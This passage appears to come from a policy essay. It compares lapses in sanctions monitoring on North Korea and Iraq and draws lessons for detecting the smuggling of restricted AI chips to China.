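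The dates don't support blaming this on the loss of the panel alone, because observers widely believe that the arsenal grew a great deal after 2006, including the years when the panel was reporting twice a year. The panel had no power to stop the evasion it described. An estimate of "a few dozen" is too vague to show whether growth sped up after April 2024.

Russia's need for ammunition gave it a reason to end the monitoring and made it a powerful customer for North Korea. If the weapons programme has sped up, Russian help may have contributed more than the lack of reports.

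North Korea has used the uncertainty to dismiss sanctions. After the 11 governments and the EU issued a statement supporting them in October 2026, Pyongyang replied that the West lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Nobody can measure how large the arsenal would be without sanctions, but that is not evidence that sanctions achieve nothing. North Korea is also partly responsible for the lack of proof, because it evades them and keeps inspectors out.

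### Two opposite errors

Iraq shows the danger of treating a loss of monitoring as proof that a country has escaped its restrictions. Suppose that in mid-1998 an analyst put the chance that Iraq was hiding banned weapons at 20%. Iraq then stopped cooperating with inspectors. A government hiding weapons would have a reason to do this, but so would one that wanted to protect its leader's security or had given up on getting sanctions lifted. If an Iraq hiding weapons was twice as likely to stop cooperating as one with nothing to hide, the chance rises to 33%.

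Nobody inspected Iraq for the next four years. The lack of inspections was no evidence about whether Iraq still had its old stocks, though it gave Iraq time to make new ones. About 700 inspections then found nothing. If they had an 80% chance of finding any hidden weapons, the probability that Iraq had such weapons fell to about 9%. In Washington's prewar debate, however, each unaccounted-for bomb and each year without inspectors made the suspicion seem stronger.

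The opposite error is to treat a lack of reports as proof of compliance. UN panel reports on North Korean evasion fell from two a year to none after April 2024, while ammunition shipments and worker deployments continued. Anyone who counted only those reports would wrongly conclude that evasion had stopped. Similarly, outsiders learned about many of Iraq's post-1998 missile purchases only after they regained access.

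Duelfer wrote that years of inspections had taught Iraqi officials what foreigners looked for, so they moved key equipment out of the buildings that American satellites were watching. Monitors who return with the same methods may find less for that reason alone, so a lack of findings can be less reassuring.

Analysts can avoid both errors by widening the range of their estimate when monitoring stops and moving the middle only if they have other evidence. In 1999 the range for Iraqi missile work should have widened quickly, because Iraq had the factories and the engineers. The range for nuclear weapons should have widened slowly, because the IAEA had found no usable material left in 1997 and a new programme would have needed years of work. BIS applies the same logic to a single check when it rates the result "unverified".

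### How far the two cases apply to chips

Inspectors in Iraq could visit sites without notice and watch factories by camera. The United States has never had that kind of access in China, so it has less to lose there than in Malaysia or Singapore, whose governments could cut off its access to data centres and customs records.

Iraq's case also differs because a single chemical warhead would have put it in violation, so the argument was about whether it had any. Everyone agrees that restricted chips have reached China, and the argument is about how many. An analyst who repeated the mistake made about Iraq would count every missing chip as smuggled, for instance by assuming that all 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips are in China.

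Saddam held back partly because he wanted the sanctions lifted. Washington has made no comparable offer to Beijing, so controls as leaky as the sanctions on Iraq could fail to restrain China. The Security Council's sanctions also bound every UN member, at least on paper, whereas Malaysia has no UN duty to enforce American chip rules.

North Korea's nuclear tests and missile launches give outsiders some warning even when monitoring is poor. A data centre full of smuggled chips gives much less warning, because even a very capable AI model is weak evidence of smuggling.

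The new monitoring team is a closer model for chips, since it pools evidence without needing China's or Russia's agreement. Its members already include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But a similar group for chips would also need shipping records from Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, and 38 North's doubts about neutral governments would apply to at least some of them. Giving countries advance notice, as the team did with 35 countries, might help because they could check their own files before being publicly accused.
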